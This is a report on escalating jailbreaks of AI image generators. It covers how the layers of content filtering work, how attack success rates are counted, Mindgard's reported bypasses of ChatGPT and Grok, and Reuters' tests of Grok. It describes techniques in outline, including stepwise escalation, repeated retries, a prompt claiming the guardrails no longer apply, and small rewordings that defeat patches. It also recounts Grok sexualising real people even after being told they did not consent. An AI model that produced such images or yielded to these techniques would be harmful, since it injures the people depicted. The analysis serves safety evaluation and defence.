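# Escalating jailbreaks of AI image generators and the limits of patching them one at a time

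## How image generators filter requests, and what counts as escalation

An image generator makes or edits pictures from written instructions, either as a standalone system or as part of a chatbot. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok all include one. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Providers forbid some images, such as sexual images of real people who have not consented, and enforce these rules with content filters. A content filter is any check that blocks a request or an image for breaking the rules. A jailbreak is input that gets the system to produce a forbidden image anyway.

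In some jailbreaks of image generators, a user sends a series of prompts, each a small step from the last, and ends with a picture that the first prompt would not have produced. Developers often respond by blocking the reported prompt, but a reworded version then works. Whether these methods succeed depends largely on what the filters examine and when.

### One request, from prompt to picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes one such set of filters. A system card is a document in which a developer sets out a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.5, which describes largely the same layers of filtering, and its *Deployment safety* index lists another for 2.6.

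The request first reaches the chat model, the language model that conducts the conversation and calls the image generator as a tool. The chat model can decline the request. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that the chat model automatically revises the prompt and that, by default, it chooses whether to draw a new image or edit one already in the conversation. Microsoft describes a similar step in its Azure service, where a language model revises the prompt and adds safety guidance before the filters run. Images 2.0 also has a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and web search. For this mode, OpenAI trained the model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one.

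The chat model has more context than any other layer because it works with the conversation so far, but it does not necessarily do much of the refusing. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and produce images, separated refusals by the model itself from blocks by the surrounding system. On image tasks, every refusal it recorded from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two models from 2025, was a block by the surrounding system.

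The next filter is a text classifier, a model that sorts requests into those that break policy and those that do not. It runs before any picture exists and blocks requests that name forbidden content, but it cannot predict what picture the generator will produce from an innocent-looking sentence.

A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks everything that enters the image tool, including the uploaded photograph. If the photograph itself breaks a rule, the process stops. An ordinary holiday picture of a real person breaks no rule, but it may be a problem when combined with the instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a step, not listed in the 2.0 card, that analyzes the two together to catch malicious edits.

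The generator then draws the image, and the same safety model examines it before the user sees it. A large advantage of this check is that it does not depend on how the user phrased the request. In OpenAI's own tests, the image layer (the checks on uploaded and finished pictures) caught more of the forbidden output than the prompt layer (the checks on the request before generation). But a picture does not show whether the person in it agreed to be depicted, or what came before it. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) had image generators draw short picture stories in which every prompt and every panel looked harmless, but the panels in order conveyed a hateful message that a check on one panel at a time would miss.

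The last step is review after the fact. OpenAI describes this fully only for help with biological weapons. Automated systems and human reviewers go through conversations, and the company suspends some accounts that show continuing misuse. For sexual and violent images, the card refers to broader online and offline monitoring without explaining it. OpenAI told the BBC in June 2026 that it combines automated systems with human review to find harmful material, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). Such review can detect a pattern across many requests, but only after the user has received the images.

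A turn is one request and its answer, and a session is one user's whole series of turns. OpenAI does not describe a live check on the whole session in the 2.0 card, though it may run one. If the published description is complete, a user who stays just inside the rules at every turn meets the same filters at the tenth turn as at the first.

### Four things that people call escalation

Repeatedly editing the same picture is normal use. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers advertises multi-turn editing as a feature, and the company presented more reliable editing across turns as an improvement in Images 2.5. A filter therefore cannot treat a long series of edits as suspicious in itself.

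Strictly, escalation is a series of prompts over which the output moves further into forbidden content. In practice, people use the word for four different things, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop another.

Most people think of escalation as planned. The user knows from the start which picture they want and works toward it through requests that each stop short of what a filter would block. A filter can detect the plan only from the requests so far, and the early ones may reveal very little. Leng and colleagues use a similar approach in their picture stories, splitting each story into two to five prompts, every one of them for an ordinary scene. They distinguish this from older multi-turn attacks, which keep modifying one picture until it breaks the rules.

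A user can escalate by repeatedly editing one image, without any plan. Each turn starts from the previous picture, which already contains the earlier changes, so the latest instruction can be short and bland. Someone may begin with an ordinary photograph and gradually drift toward a prohibited image. A filter that checks only whether each instruction breaks a rule can find no violation at any turn. Lee and colleagues tested this form of escalation with four-turn sequences, in which every instruction after the first applied to the image from the turn before. They wrote each sequence with a fixed target in mind, so their test combines planned steps with successive edits, as real sessions presumably do too.

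A user can also retry the same prompt without changing it. Strictly speaking, this isn't escalation, because neither the request nor the target changes. Image generators work partly at random and return a different picture each time, so a request that fails once may pass later. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example where p is 1% and K is 392, which makes the chance of success about 98%. They also tested repeated tries on a text model, Llama 2 7B, using 160 prompts from an earlier study. That study had reported success on 31% of the prompts with one plain try each. Fifty tries per prompt, at a setting that makes the answers more random, raised the figure to 83%. The best purpose-built jailbreak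 in the earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies' graders were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but repeated tries alone seem to work on nearly as many prompts as the best jailbreak.

An open-ended prompt can also lead the system itself to choose worse subjects. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes a prompt of this kind that the British security company Mindgard tried on ChatGPT. The prompt named no subject, and ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised images. Because the user supplies no forbidden idea, a text classifier has nothing to match and a search for bad intent may find none, which leaves only the check on the finished image. The case is less clearly escalation in the strict sense than the coverage suggests, because the BBC described a range of bad images but did not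 report that they grew worse from one to the next.

All four of these happen while the system stays the same, usually within a session. The cycle of patch and variant runs over weeks. A patch is a change that a developer makes after release to stop a reported jailbreak, and a variant is a reworded or adapted form of the jailbreak that gets past the patch. Mindgard reported the open-ended ChatGPT prompt in May 2026, OpenAI added safeguards, and further small changes to the wording still produced concerning images. This cycle is different from escalation, although both involve small changes to a prompt. A jailbreak that needs only one prompt can go through many rounds of patch and variant without any escalation, and a session can escalate on a system that nobody has patched.

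### Attack success rate and its units

Researchers usually summarize such tests with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a violating output, meaning an image that a person or another model judges to break the provider's rules. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt.

A hypothetical test has ten sessions of four prompts each, and every prompt returns two images, for a total of 80. A grader finds that eight of the images violate the rules. Two prompts returned two violating images each and four returned one each, so six prompts produced violations. Those six prompts came from five of the sessions.

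| Unit of counting | Attempts | With a violating output | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Prompt | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Session | 10 | 5 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per image describes the generator's output, while the rate per session is closer to what a persistent user can expect. The session rate also depends on session length, so it would probably rise with eight turns instead of four, even if the system stayed the same. A tester who graded only the last image of each session would get yet another figure.

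Published studies differ in what they count. OpenAI counted images in the 2.0 card. Its thinking mode produced so few violating images that the company reran the same 3,112 prompts until it had 6,944 images. In the 2.5 card, it reported shares of prompts. Leng and colleagues counted sessions and retried once whenever a model refused. They computed their headline rates over the 4,717 of 4,950 sessions that yielded a full set of pictures, leaving out the other 233.

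Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, since the rate normally counts the goals achieved, not the attacks that worked. Their main example is a study of text models that reported rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The first method had 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival had a single response, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

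Errors by the grader distort the rate further. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real violations that the grader flags, and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. On average, a test will report a rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail half the time and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader tends to over-flag one system's outputs and miss the other's violations, the test reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second, so a buyer comparing them would see a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

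A yes-or-no grade also cannot show escalation, because it counts an image that barely breaks a rule the same as one that breaks it grossly. Lee and colleagues add a severity scale on which a refusal scores 0, a harmless image 1, a moderate risk 2 and a high risk 3. They average the scores over prompts, but scoring every turn of a session would show whether the output was getting worse.

### Kinds of evidence

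Much of what the public knows about these jailbreaks comes from case reports, each describing a flaw that one team found. A case report can establish that a flaw exists, which is a good use of red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system break its rules), but it does not show how often the attack works. In Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard said that a jailbreak worked on Grok and sent Axios a video of it. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may well be true, but readers cannot tell whether the prompt works one time in three or one time in three hundred. Mindgard also makes money by finding such flaws, and outsiders cannot easily check its claims because news outlets have good reason to withhold the prompts.

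Field tests do supply a count. Testers send a planned set of requests to the public product, so they test the whole chain of filters, including any that the developer has never described. The main weakness of these tests is that the provider may change a filter halfway through without telling anyone. A refusal also rarely reveals which layer caused it.

In a controlled experiment, researchers hold the target constant and vary one thing, such as whether a request comes in one piece or in steps. Without this control, they couldn't tell whether the steps themselves make a difference, but it also makes the experiment less like ordinary use. Leng and colleagues kept each model's default settings to stay closer to ordinary use, but they reached the models through developer interfaces and wrote the prompts themselves. Such experiments measure what a system will let through and provide little evidence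 of how often people attempt these requests.

Developers test their own systems with thousands of prompts, using a model to grade the results, and can rerun these automated tests after every change. Most are static, meaning the prompts are fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive test changes its prompts in response to what the system does. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2.5 card that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and that the automated labels may contain errors. The fixed set is the more important limit for escalation, because a user who escalates chooses each prompt after seeing the last result.

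## Case reports of flaws that were fixed and reopened

In the first half of 2026, the security company Mindgard reported two flaws in ChatGPT's image generation. OpenAI said it had acted on both, but Mindgard then produced more violating images each time. Exploiting the first flaw involved escalation, while the second needed only one open-ended prompt. Enough dates are public to follow each flaw through the cycle of patch and variant.

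### The first flaw and its repair

Mindgard found the first flaw on 1 January and reported it to OpenAI on 28 January, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). The jailbreak let users make sexualised images of fictional and real people. *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), a blog post by the security software company Malwarebytes, describes output that grew more explicit over a few short steps, so this was escalation in the strict sense. Neither account gives the number of attempts.

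OpenAI confirmed on 10 February that it had fixed the flaw, according to Infobae's *Así bloquean Google y OpenAi la creación de imágenes prohibidas* (2026). That was 13 days after Mindgard reported the flaw and nine days before Mindgard published its findings. In a statement to CNET, a spokesperson thanked the researchers and described the problem as a bug that the company had quickly dealt with. Private disclosure is supposed to work roughly this way, giving the developer time to fix a flaw before other people learn of it. OpenAI may also have had a reason to hurry. Two weeks before it received the report, X had restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people after a public outcry, as Wagner reported in *XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash* (2026).

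In June, after OpenAI's patch, Mindgard told the BBC that an alternative approach still produced nude images of real people, and it showed the BBC a new one, according to a BBC report republished by the news site Graphic Online. Malwarebytes instead says that Mindgard tweaked the same prompt. If a tweak was enough, OpenAI's patch was narrow, but if Mindgard needed a different approach, the patch may have closed the original route completely and left another open. The BBC's version is probably more reliable, because its reporters dealt with the researchers directly. They mention small changes of wording only for the second flaw, so Malwarebytes may have merged the two cases.

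The image model had probably changed by June as well. The BBC names only the chat model, GPT-5.4, which it calls the latest public version of ChatGPT. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), published on the same day as the BBC report, calls it the second most recent version. Neither the BBC nor Malwarebytes names the image generator. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 dates from April 2026, so Images 2.0 most likely generated the pictures in May and June, and an older model generated the ones in January.

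This makes the return of the first flaw harder to interpret. OpenAI's fix may have been too narrow from the start. Or it may have worked on the old generator but not carried over to the new one, which could happen if OpenAI had trained the old model to refuse such requests instead of adding a filter around it. The published dates fit both explanations.

### A prompt without a forbidden subject

The second flaw came from a prompt that people were sharing online because it produced funny, uncanny pictures. In early May, Mindgard found that changing a word or two could make the pictures sexual and violent, according to its July 2026 post, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*.

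Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they say they got around the block easily. OpenAI took more action when the BBC contacted it, and said it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt". By the time the BBC published its report on 18 June, Mindgard had made further small changes to the wording and was again getting images it considered concerning. In its July post, Mindgard said it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix. If the researchers are right about the earlier block, OpenAI patched this flaw at least twice in about six weeks, and a variant got past the patch each time.

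This prompt named no subject. Most jailbreaks disguise a request for a particular forbidden image, which a good enough filter could in principle detect in a single prompt or across a series of prompts. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told the BBC that ChatGPT had produced gory and sexualised images "of its own volition" in response to what he called a perfectly innocent-looking instruction.

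That description goes too far. Mindgard wrote that the prompt told ChatGPT its guardrails no longer applied, and Malwarebytes reports that the wording also implied graphic content. The user therefore named no subject but strongly hinted at the kind of picture to expect. A model trained on human writing could easily associate talk of lifted restrictions with what restrictions usually forbid. The original viral prompt, which serves as a rough control, produced creepy pictures that people shared for fun. Changing a word or two made the output much worse, so the wording seems to explain a good part of the result. A proper comparison would run both versions many times and count the violating images from each.

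OpenAI's prompt layer could also detect the hint. A text classifier could learn to recognise claims that the rules have been switched off, even in a prompt that mentions no forbidden act. OpenAI's phrase "this type of prompt" would fit such a safeguard, although the company did not say what it had built.

The failure of the image layer is more puzzling, because these pictures were sexualised, violent or both, whatever the prompt said. Malwarebytes points out that neither the text classifier nor the later check on the output stopped them. The rule that the check has to apply may be part of the difficulty. OpenAI's guidance on ChatGPT's behaviour, quoted by the BBC, forbids erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual acts and extreme gore, but makes exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts. A picture of a severe injury could be a still from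 a horror film, and it may be impossible to tell from the picture alone whether an exception applies. The image layer may also have blocked most of the output. Mindgard published some of the images that got through, but the check's failure rate is unknown without a count of the blocked ones.

### Two readings of the same patch

Mindgard thinks OpenAI added "a pretty simple classifier" instead of fixing the model's underlying tendency to produce such material, because minor changes to the prompt brought the images back. If that is right, OpenAI could keep blocking individual wordings without making the model any less likely to draw these images.

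OpenAI told the BBC that it uses several layers of protection, backed by human review. The BBC understood that the company was still rolling out measures that "encourage the model not to generate images in response to the prompt". If this is accurate, OpenAI was trying to change how the model responds as well as what the filters block. Mindgard's account doesn't mention the changes to the model. But these measures still target one prompt, so they may not affect the more general tendency that worries Mindgard.

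Infobae had reported in February that OpenAI's protections include collections of prompts that the system refuses automatically. This gives Mindgard's view some support, since a small rewording can get a prompt past a list of known ones. But Infobae also mentioned active monitoring and updated moderation filters, and did not say which of these measures OpenAI used against either flaw.

Mindgard's main evidence, a variant that still works, does not show whether OpenAI's new safeguard blocks most rewordings or only the original wording. Suppose the safeguard stops 95 of every 100 rewordings. A skilled tester who tries 50 would still find two or three that work, on average, and could truthfully report that small changes defeat the patch. The tester could report the same thing if the safeguard stopped only the original wording. To distinguish the two cases, outsiders would need to know how many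 variants Mindgard tried and how many of those same variants had worked before the patch. Neither the BBC report nor Mindgard's July post gives those numbers.

Mindgard's second argument for an underlying tendency is that different systems responded differently to the same prompt. ChatGPT's images looked realistic, while Grok's were more stylised. Garraghan suggested that the difference could come from each company's training data, and Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the flaw, also believes that ChatGPT's output reflects its training data. The comparison shows that the prompt alone cannot explain the images, but training data is only one of several differences between the two products. For instance, ChatGPT's chat model can rewrite the prompt before the image generator receives it, and each company's filters remove different pictures before users see them. Mindgard could see only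 the images that remained after these steps, and it judged their style by eye.

Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and an expert in evaluating AI models, who was not involved in the research, told the BBC that the companies face a "mountainous" task. She called it a game of cat and mouse, in which better protections lead to more sophisticated ways around them. This helps explain OpenAI's difficulty, but the variants in this case do not seem to have been especially sophisticated. Mindgard described them as small edits to a prompt that OpenAI already knew about.

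### Grok and the role of chance

On 11 June, while OpenAI was still dealing with the original, Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. It wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address the next day and received an automated response that day. It published its findings on 14 July. Axios then reported that Mindgard's video showed the jailbreak still working over the weekend, but that Grok repeatedly refused Axios's own attempts. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment, so there is no explanation from the developer for the difference.

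Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which is plausible if each try is independent. If a prompt works with probability p on each try, the chance of getting only refusals in n tries is (1 − p)^n. A journalist who tries a few times may therefore see only refusals, while a researcher who keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed at least once. Axios did not say how many times it tried, and Mindgard did not say how many tries came before its video. The table uses five tries for the journalist and thirty for the researcher as an illustration.

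| Chance of success per try | Journalist gets five refusals | Researcher succeeds at least once in thirty tries | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% | 59% | 96% | 57% |
| 50% | 3% | almost 100% | 3% |

At a success rate of 10%, the most likely result is the one that Axios reported, with each side telling the truth about what it saw. Five refusals in a row are weaker evidence of a working safeguard than they may seem, because they rule out only success rates above about 45% per try, with 95% confidence. The video shows that the success rate was above zero when Mindgard recorded it, but one success is compatible with almost any higher rate.

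The same randomness can look like a larger or smaller problem depending on how testers count successes. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* describes tests in which researchers at White Circle counted an attack on an image generator as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. If each image independently had a 10% chance of breaking the rules, the attack would count as successful 27% of the time.

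The conflicting results for Grok could have causes other than chance. SpaceXAI may have changed a filter between the weekend and Axios's test. The results may also have come from different types of account or different countries. Wagner reported that in January the company had limited some image features to paying users and blocked certain images only in countries where they are illegal. Earlier turns in a session could affect the answer too. These explanations would break the assumption that tries are independent, because some users would be refused almost every time and others almost never. To separate these causes from chance, testers could run the same prompt many times on free and paid accounts on the same day.

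SpaceXAI's rules may come closer to permitting some of the Grok images Mindgard obtained than OpenAI's rules would. SpaceXAI's terms of service warn that answers may involve sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or enter suggestive language, Axios reported. Mindgard called the images "socially unacceptable" and in need of closer regulation, which is different from saying they broke SpaceXAI's own policy. Garraghan told Axios that users could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people. That would be a much clearer violation given the January restrictions, but Axios does not report that Mindgard demonstrated it on Grok.

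### Evidence from a company that sells red teaming

Mindgard sells red teaming, and its July post lists the need for independent red teaming among its main lessons for other organisations, so it has an interest in finding flaws and making them sound serious. That interest matters little to whether the ChatGPT flaws existed, because OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the first and added safeguards in response to the second. The BBC also saw how Mindgard prompted the chatbot and some of the resulting images.

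It matters more for how bad the problem looks. A company in this position has good reason to publish its most shocking results and little reason to publish a long run of refusals. Garraghan told the BBC and Axios that his team would probably have found worse material with more time. He may be right, but his company had not run those tests, so his prediction deserves less weight than the images the BBC examined.

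None of these reports shows how common the problem is among ordinary users. Estimating that would require both the success rate per try and the number of people who enter such a prompt. For the second flaw, that number could be fairly large, because the harmless version of the prompt was already popular and the harmful one differed by only a word or two. People following the trend could have reached it while experimenting. Neither OpenAI nor Mindgard has published a count of users who did.

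The reports also do not show that ChatGPT is worse protected than its rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found jailbreaks in every system it examined in 2025, according to the BBC, so another successful jailbreak is not very surprising. Mindgard says its prompt works on a variety of other models, but it describes only Grok in any detail.

### How developers responded

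Case reports are more useful for showing how developers respond once they know about a flaw. OpenAI fixed the first ChatGPT flaw before the public heard about it. It announced new safeguards for the second only after the BBC contacted it, more than two weeks after Mindgard first reported the problem.

In an earlier case, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on X in January 2024. Microsoft then added safeguards to Designer, its image generator, according to 404 Media reporting relayed by Michigan Public (2024). Microsoft acted after a real person had been harmed, whereas Mindgard's reports gave OpenAI a chance to act on test images. The brief account of Microsoft's change does not include a later test, so it is unclear from that account whether the new safeguards held.

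Developers may respond mainly to publicity, but these cases are skewed evidence, because repairs that nobody writes about leave little public trace. A developer may still act on a report after sending an automated reply, and Mindgard's researchers suspect that OpenAI tried to block their second prompt before the BBC got involved. The flaws that reach the news are probably also more shocking than most. 0DIN's *OpenAI DALL-E3 Guardrail Jailbreak via "Artistic Escalation" Tactic*, an entry from a Mozilla-founded programme that rewards researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems, describes gradual escalation on an older OpenAI image model in 2025 and rates the flaw's social impact as minimal.

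## Field tests of Grok and other tools in public use

In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools in stages after users had flooded the platform with sexualised images of real people. Regulators and journalists were already watching, so outsiders tested the restrictions within days. The episode provides little evidence of how people defeat a well-defended image generator, because it began with weak filters rather than skilled evasion. It better illustrates reactive restriction, since X closed one route at a time while others stayed open.

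### Restrictions on one route at a time

Users could reach Grok's image tools by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread on X, using a private chatbot inside X, or going to Grok's own website and app, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.) Just before Christmas 2025, the developer xAI, now SpaceXAI, added an edit button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Within days, users were making sexualised images of women and some children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. The commissioner took no position on the total.

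X's first restriction, on 8 or 9 January depending on the source, stopped non-paying users from generating images through the @Grok account. Verified users requested 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Futurism reported that paying users could still get @Grok to undress people, and that Grok's website produced extremely graphic images for free. xAI, however, told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January it had also stopped @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people.

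On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this block applied worldwide, but that X blocked the generation of such images only in countries where they are illegal. Generation, unlike editing, can start from a written description alone, so under these rules a user in any other country could still describe a real person and ask for a new image of this kind.

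xAI says it extended @Grok's safeguards to the private chatbot, the website and the app on the same day, for paying and non-paying users alike. But AI Forensics reported on 20 January that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images, and that the website and app had produced far more explicit material than the account on X. By late January, the best-protected route seems to have been the public account, where the images had caused the outcry.

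If Grok's public account refused a request, the user could submit it unchanged on the website, whereas Mindgard had to reword its ChatGPT prompt after each patch.

### Plain requests and public escalation

X Corp. and xAI blamed "adversarial users" for the images. They told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that these users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards with innocuous-sounding words. Some users probably did, but swapping one word for another is a very simple jailbreak. It may have worked because xAI's filtering included classifiers that check for specific keywords.

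Most users do not seem to have needed even that much. AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough and concluded that users had not circumvented anything. The Reuters test described below supports this conclusion, since reporters told Grok outright that the people in the photographs did not consent.

Copyleaks' *Nonconsensual Image Manipulation via Grok Continues* reports escalation across users in several threads on X, where one user asked for a mildly sexualised version of a picture and others then asked for more explicit ones. Copyleaks, which sells tools that detect AI-made content, described a few cases and did not estimate how common they were. If each person makes only one request, no single user's session shows the escalation, so a filter would have to follow the picture or the thread instead of the user.

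### What the count of Grok images measured

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first of two AI Forensics studies of image tools in public use, found that 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear. This is the most widely repeated figure about Grok. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images, regardless of content, that @Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. He then used a Google Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person and how that person was dressed.

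The 53% is a share of images and does not measure how many people Grok undressed. It would include images of people who were already wearing swimwear in the original photograph, invented characters, and users who asked for pictures of themselves. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reported that the fractions held, but a sample of that size can confirm a share near one half only to within about ten percentage points.

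Bouchaud collected pictures that @Grok had posted, so the figure leaves out requests @Grok refused and is not an attack success rate either. The posted images could have looked much the same even if it had refused nine out of ten such requests.

Bouchaud provides some indirect evidence about consent. Almost all mentions of @Grok were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person asking had not written the original post. But this figure covers all requests to @Grok, including questions, and he estimated that at least a quarter of the mentions asked for images. The evidence makes a lack of consent likely in many cases but doesn't show how many.

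AI Forensics reported that the share of images showing minimal attire had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A fall that large, from about half, is unlikely to be chance unless the later sample was tiny. It is the best independent evidence that something X did had an effect. The timing suggests that the previous week's changes caused the fall, rather than the announcement of 14 January.

It is harder to say which of those changes mattered. xAI may have improved the filters on @Grok, as it told the commissioner. The payment requirement excluded most of the people who had been making images, and the remaining subscribers may have asked for different things. Some users may have stopped because of the publicity and the threat of punishment. To separate the effect of better filters from that of a change in demand, a tester would have to send the same requests before and after the changes.

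### Nine journalists and two rounds of prompts

Reuters came closer to such a test in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), for which nine reporters prompted Grok after X had announced the curbs. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that they were six men and three women in the United States and Britain. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

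The first round ran from 14 to 16 January, starting on the day of X's announcement. The second ran on 27 and 28 January, five days after Reuters first asked the companies for comment. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53% to 80% |

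The share fell by 14 percentage points, but some or all of that could be chance. The standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), or about 8.8 points, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from roughly −3 to 32 points. The results are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no change or a slight worsening. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness.

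The real uncertainty is probably even greater, because the formula treats every prompt as independent. The reporters sent some prompts as follow-ups in the same conversation, where one success may make the next more likely. Even if the prompts had all been independent, Reuters would have needed about 140 in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

Both rounds also took place after the announcement, so even a larger sample could not have shown whether the restrictions worked, because there was no round from early January to compare against. A clear fall between the two rounds could have meant that X was still rolling out its measures, or that the companies had made a new change once Reuters began asking questions.

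Even the lower end of the second round's interval implies that Grok was complying with about half of such requests two weeks after X had said it would block them. Reuters found that the public account had stopped producing images on the earlier scale, which agrees with AI Forensics' count, but that the chatbot still produced them when reporters asked.

The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined to make any images. These refusals are the strongest evidence in the episode that Grok's filters were weak, because they show that the requests could be refused as written. Refusing plain requests does not mean the three would also resist escalation, as the first ChatGPT flaw shows.

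In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said that they would use the image to degrade the person. The published figures don't show whether Grok ignored these warnings, because that depends on how often the warnings also appeared in the prompts that failed, which the figures don't cover. If nearly all the failed prompts contained one, the warnings may have prevented some images.

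Grok said the request was inappropriate in response to only seven of the 98 prompts. In the other 17 cases where it failed to produce the requested image, it did not answer, gave a generic error or returned a picture of someone else, apparently an invented person. Filters may have caused some of these failures and ordinary faults the others. Counting every missing image as a successful refusal would overstate how well the safeguards work.

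One exchange involved escalation in the strict sense. A reporter in London asked for a sexualised picture of a male colleague, received it, then asked for something more humiliating and added that the man had been abused as a child. Grok complied, and continued after the reporter said the colleague was in tears. But the steps do not seem to have been needed to get past a filter, because the first request had already succeeded. The reporter had also said outright that the man did not consent, which was a clear reason for Grok to stop.

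X and xAI did not answer detailed questions about the results or say what they had changed between the rounds. xAI repeatedly sent an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### Later checks by journalists

The Guardian and the Verge ran smaller checks that also found gaps in the January restrictions. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described the safeguards as flimsy. They stopped some of the more obvious requests, but users could still get around them by rephrasing. Grok had begun to follow the same cycle of patches and workarounds as ChatGPT.

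Two thirds of the Reuters reporters were men, and the reporters used photographs of themselves and one another. If the safeguards protected women better than men, as Engadget's headline suggests, the overall rate could overstate how often Grok complied with requests about women, who were the targets of most of the real abuse. Publishing the results by the sex of the person in the photograph would settle this.

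IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found such deepfakes on Grok's website in June 2026. xAI and X did not respond to questions, but the material soon disappeared from the website, and X took down links to it for breaking its rules. After a similar NBC report in April, X's safety team had said that the company prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people.

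The images WIRED found on the website in June do not prove that the filters were still letting such requests through, unless the images were generated after January. Mindgard's report of a prompt that worked on Grok that same month is more direct evidence about the generator. WIRED's finding is evidence about the detection of images that already exist, since the companies removed these only after journalists asked about them.

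### Editing models without filters

The second AI Forensics study, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The site also hosts Spaces, small apps that let anyone run a model in a web browser. On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task, then had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of these, only 3% checked the finished output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

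They then identified the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and asked each one to undress a person in a photograph. The photograph was AI-generated, so no real person was involved. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers did not disguise the request or split it into steps and, as far as they report, did not try a second time.

This result is a baseline for what an editing model may do without a prompt layer or image layer between it and the user. Only the model's own training could stop it from producing the picture, and that training failed to do so in seven of the nine models.

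A baseline like this also shows which systems are suitable for testing escalation, since researchers can measure its effect only on a system that usually refuses the direct request. If the first plain request already works, a series of small steps cannot improve on it, and a comparison would show no difference. That result would not show that escalation is harmless, because the system had no defence for it to defeat.

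The figure of seven in nine, or 78%, is rough because the researchers tested only nine models, once each. They chose the models by their ranking on the site, but even a random sample of this size would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 94%. The 78% falls between Reuters' two results for Grok, but this does not show that Grok had no working filters, because Bouchaud and Semenzin asked for nudity and the Reuters reporters did not.

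To find out what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. Every user received an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests, of which a model classified 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. These two groups may overlap.

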